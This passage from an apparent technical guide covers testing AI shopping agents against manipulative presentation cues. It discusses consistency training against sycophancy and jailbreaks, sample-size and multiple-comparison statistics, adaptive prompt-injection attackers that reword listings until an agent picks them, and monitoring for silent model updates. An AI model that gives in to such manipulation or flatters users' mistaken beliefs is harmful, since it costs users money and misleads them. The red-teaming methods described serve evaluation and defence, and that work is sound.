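*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. In one version, the model answers a plain prompt, and its answer becomes the training target for the same prompt with the cue added. Another version matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) report in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs.

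Consistency training does not teach a model when a cue is right. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four consistency training methods on two small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and the main cue was a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods reduced the hint's influence, but correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Changing one method's training targets to account for whether the hint was correct mostly just weakened the protection.

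The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. During training, the hint always came before the question. With the Llama model, the activation method removed 82% of the harmful effect for hints before the answer options but only 17% for equally strong hints after them. On a shop page, a badge can appear above, beside or below the product's details, so a builder would need to vary its position in both training and testing.

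Given these results, consistency training suits uninformative cues better than informative ones. If the builder shuffles the options, their order carries no information, so a model loses nothing by learning to ignore it. But a model that learns to ignore badges also loses the useful information in honest ones.

Training on shuffled lists did not fully remove order sensitivity in Khan and L's tests. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) points out that such training treats each order as a separate example and never directly penalizes the model for changing its answer when the order changes. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) instead rewards the model for giving the same answer across several orders of the same question's options. With four options, it uses the four cyclic shifts plus the reverse order, which changes which options follow each other.

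Nobody seems to have published a test of such training on a shopping agent shown badges and sales wording. Gupta and colleagues' hints are a reasonable stand-in for a label that points to one option, but their models had no prices or ratings to compare.

### When to use each measure

All of these measures leave the cue where the model can read it, so a seller can keep trying new wordings until one works. They are best used in addition to removing cues, or where cues can't be removed.

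| Measure | Worth using when | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore a cue | The builder can't change the input and has measured a benefit on the deployed model | That the cue stops affecting choices |
| Stated preference | The user really holds it and the agent can check it, as with total price | A sound choice between options that tie on it |
| More reasoning | The task requires careful comparison, or the model tends to accept defaults | Resistance to false labels that look like evidence |
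| Consistency training | The builder controls the weights and the cue is empty, such as list order | Protection against new cues, or against the same cue in a new place |

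## Testing the agent before release and after each model update

No remedy described so far works equally well on every model, so a builder has to test the finished agent, with its prompt, reasoning setting and any canonicalization in place. An *acceptance test* is a fixed set of trials on which the agent must reach a pass mark, chosen in advance, before release.

### Choice sets

Some trials need a best option that a program can verify. In CAVEAT, Li and colleagues wrote each request so that exactly one product met every requirement and was best on every stated preference. They surrounded it with near misses, such as products that beat it on one preference but broke a requirement. An agent that sorts by a single preference, such as weight, and takes the first result will often buy the wrong product. The researchers invented all the names so that a model couldn't rely on brand information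 from its training data. One researcher completed every task by hand in the neutral shop to confirm that each was solvable.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) includes a decoy that meets the user's requirement and has the highest rating, but costs 10–25% more than the right choice. In 12% of its test situations, no option qualifies within the budget, and the agent should book nothing and say so.

Other trials should offer options that are equal, or nearly equal, on everything the user asked for. No choice in these trials is a mistake, but they show how many sales a cue can move from one seller to another. In Cherep and colleagues' trials, cues swayed models most when the options were this closely matched.

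### One cue at a time, then together

For each choice set, the builder makes a control page and a copy that differs in one cue. The cue goes on an option that isn't the best one or, if the options are nearly tied, on one picked at random.

Li and colleagues tested eight kinds of steering this way. GPT-5.6 Sol, at low reasoning effort, bought the best product in all 60 control runs, but in only 38 with sponsored placement, 45 with biased ranking and 50 with prices revealed late. Each of the other five kinds reduced the number of best-product purchases by between one and six. The eight separate drops add up to 105 percentage points, but switching on all eight together lowered the rate by 48.3 points. A builder therefore can't add single-cue results to predict the effect of a real page. Adding them could also underestimate the effect, if two cues that do little alone change the choice together.

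Five cues, each present or absent, have 32 combinations. A builder who can't test them all should at least test all five together, and separately test any combination that a seller gets as a package, such as a top position with the "Sponsored" label.

### What to record

| Measure | How to calculate it | Choice sets |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of sets in which reordering changes the choice, next to the share in which an identical rerun does | All |
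| Shift in choice share | An option's share with the cue minus its share without it | Mainly near ties |
| Loss to the user | Value of the best option minus value of the chosen one | Known best option |
| Clean accuracy | Share of correct choices with no cues added | Known best option |

Suppose a user wants the cheapest power bank under $40. The cheapest one costs $30 and the agent pays $35, so the loss is $5. When quality matters too, CAVEAT's graded score is a useful model. A product that breaks a requirement scores zero. For any other product, the score is the average, across preferences, of the squared share of the possible improvement that the purchase achieved. On price alone, the $35 power bank saves $5 of the possible $10 below the $40 limit, so it scores 0.25.

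Across five models, the steering in CAVEAT lowered the average score from 0.835 to 0.263 and raised purchases of the promoted products from 1.3% to 62.8% of runs. Both measures are necessary because GPT-5.6 Luna bought a promoted product in only 13.3% of runs but chose badly for other reasons and scored 0.011. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise recommends keeping such measures separate.

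### How many runs

Suppose the agent picks a certain wrong option 10% of the time, and the builder wants to detect a cue that raises this to 15%. The usual approximation for the number of independent runs in each arm (with and without the cue) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, n is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 runs per arm. Detecting a rise to 20% would take only about 200 runs per arm.

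Repeated runs on the same products aren't independent, because whatever makes the agent favor one stapler affects every run that includes it. Suppose the builder gets 680 runs by repeating 20 choice sets 34 times each. If results within a set have a correlation of just 0.1, the runs carry as much information as 680 / (1 + 33 × 0.1), or about 158 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test.

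Showing each choice set both with and without the cue and analyzing the difference cancels out much of the variation between products. But the cue's effect may also vary by product, and more reruns can't average that away. In a worked example, Miller shows that answering 198 questions ten times each instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from about 13 points to 7.5. By Miller's formula, even unlimited reruns would not get it below 6.6. Once each set has a few runs, adding new sets helps the builder more than further reruns.

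*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard formulas for error margins when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. In the extreme case, an agent makes no wrong choices in 60 independent runs and the standard formula gives a margin of zero, although the true error rate could be nearly 5%.

Testing many cues also produces false alarms. Five cues on eight kinds of product make 40 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and no cue has any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 87%. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies it to every comparison, including any the user might prefer not to report.

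### A rank effect that did not hold up

*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) studied which sources an AI search agent cites when several support the same fact. The GPT-5.4 agent cited 85.1% of documents that first appeared at the top of a result list and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But search engines put better documents first, so this 42.3-point gap combines the effects of rank and quality.

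To separate the two, the researchers selected 113 pairs of documents without looking at their ranks or citations. Both documents in a pair came from the same search and supported the same fact. The researchers saved the agent's record up to the final answer, swapped the two documents and had the model write the answer again. They also rewrote one document in each pair, the target, both as plain prose and as structured text with headings and lists. Each pair had four trials, one for each combination of order and style, making 452 in total. Because some pairs concerned the same fact, the researchers analyzed the 113 pairs as 89 independent groups.

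| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target cited at all, higher against lower place | +7.9 points | 1.1 to 14.9 |
| The same, in 56 held-out pairs | 0.0 points | −5.4 to 5.4 |
| Target cited at all, structured text against prose | +4.5 points | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Citations of the target per answer, structured text against prose | +0.50 | 0.20 to 0.84 |

The rank effect in the first row looks significant by itself (p = 0.035), and the researchers had declared the test in advance. But it was one of 16 secondary tests, and Holm's correction raised its p-value to 0.35. The effect was also absent in the held-out pairs. The gain in citations per answer from structured text remained significant after the correction.

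The held-out pairs don't rule out a small rank effect. Their interval reaches 5.4 points, and the two rank estimates are only about 1.8 standard errors apart. The held-out trials also used the documents' original text, while the main trials used rewritten text. Even so, a builder who had redesigned an agent around the 7.9-point result would have acted on weak evidence. It is safer to reserve some choice sets before the first run and use them once, to check the main test's findings.

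Selvam and Ghosh also regenerated 120 answers from identical input, and in 15% of them the agent changed whether it cited the target. If a builder reorders the sources and sees the same 15% change, the order might therefore have had no effect.

### Testing against an adaptive attacker

Testing with a fixed list of badges and boasts can't show how the agent handles a seller who keeps rewording a listing until the agent chooses it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time. The attack success rates originally reported for most of those defenses were near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defenses that did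 well on fixed tests.

These attacks mostly used instructions, so their success rates can't be used to estimate the effect of badges or wording. The nearest figure for emphasis in documents is the 8 points that Zhou and colleagues' attacker gained by knowing the normalization program. The testing method is still useful, however. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and refines the attack separately for each defense. For a shopping agent, the attacker should also have the same powers as a real seller, who can usually edit a listing's title, pictures and description but not a rival's price.

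The test report should state how many attempts the attacker had. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest query budget. The builder should then test the most successful wording on new choice sets, because the best score from 100 attempts is partly due to luck.

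### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark can start from the harm of a wrong choice:

highest acceptable rise in wrong choices = acceptable loss per choice / average loss per wrong choice.

If a wrong power bank costs the user $4 on average and the builder accepts an average loss of 10 cents per purchase, the limit on extra wrong choices caused by cues is 2.5 per 100 purchases. No experiment can determine the acceptable loss, so someone has to judge it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a separate limit for each kind of risk and acknowledge that they set their own limits by intuition. Whoever approves the agent should record who chose the limit and why before seeing any results.

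The agent should pass only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the rise in its error rate is below the limit. Finding "no significant effect" isn't enough, since a very small test would let almost any agent pass. If a cue has no effect and the agent errs 10% of the time anyway, it needs about 2,260 independent runs per arm for an 80% chance of passing at a limit of 2.5 points. If the agent has to pass the test for every cue, the builder doesn't need Holm's correction for this decision, because an agent that one cue sways too much must still pass the test for that cue.

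Some limits are too strict to test. If a wrong laptop costs the user $200, the same 10 cents allows only 5 extra errors in 10,000 choices, and even 6,000 runs without an error would barely be enough to show that the agent meets that limit. The builder then has to rely on other protection, such as a program that enforces the requirements or a user who compares the pick with the runner-up. The builder also has to rely on such protection when the harm is hard to measure in money, as with an allergic reaction.

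Near ties need a separate limit, because the harm there falls on rival sellers. How much of that is acceptable is also a judgment.

### Rerunning the test

A new model version, prompt, reasoning setting, page layout, badge or data feed can invalidate an earlier passing test result. For example, the Gemini update reversed a row preference. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or evaluators publish each release's sensitivity to position, badges and prices, which would warn builders of such changes.

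Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model a provider serves may not be the one described in published evaluations. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 model interfaces for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 likely changes on 29 of the interfaces. At GPT-4.1's prices, this monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year. It works only where the interface returns these probabilities, and it doesn't show whether a change affects the agent's choices, so any detected change should trigger the full test.

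*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one, and measuring drift as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g(x) is the outcome for request x. For a shopping agent, the outcome can be the option it chose. A change may be an improvement, so D only identifies the requests that someone should inspect. The builder should compare it with the rate of change between identical reruns of the old version.

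If an agent shuffles its options in live use, developers can also check it between tests without running extra trials. The order is random, as on the randomized shop page, so a growing share of picks from one position suggests that the model has changed.

### Logging what the agent saw

de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, describe an agent booking a resort on a fixed budget. The page gives a nightly rate but doesn't mention tax. If the final charge exceeds the budget, the only record of the terms on display is the agent's own. Payment protocols for agents sign the transaction, but not the decision that led to it.

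The log should therefore contain the options exactly as the model received them, including their order and any badges, along with the original page, the prompt, the model version, the settings and the choice. If the agent chose from coded records, it should also contain the key that links codes to products. A builder can then replay a disputed purchase as Selvam and Ghosh replayed answers, changing one cue and rerunning only the final choice. A merchant may still question a log kept by the agent's operator, so a copy held by an independent party is stronger evidence.

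### When to ask the user

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates missing facts, which an agent can look up, from preferences that only the user can settle. But an agent can't always look up the facts. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed 330 online merchants with automated visitors that identified themselves, and could determine the full price at only 18. An agent that can't determine the full price should tell the user before paying.

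In a prompt from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), choosing among equally plausible options without a clear basis is a sign that the agent should ask for clarification. A builder can check for this by having the agent choose again with the options reordered or the badges removed. If the agent picks a different option, its choice may depend on presentation or chance.

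Questions also take up the user's time, and *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget for interruptions. Asking is usually worthwhile when the expected loss from a wrong choice exceeds the value of the attention the question takes. A 30% chance of losing $4 is an expected loss of $1.20, which justifies a question that takes 50 cents' worth of the user's attention. The agent can pick at random between two identical staplers. The acceptance test should also count questions, because an agent that always asks would never make a wrong choice.

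When the agent asks the user, it should show the candidates in the same format and in random order. Otherwise the cue that swayed the agent may sway the user too.
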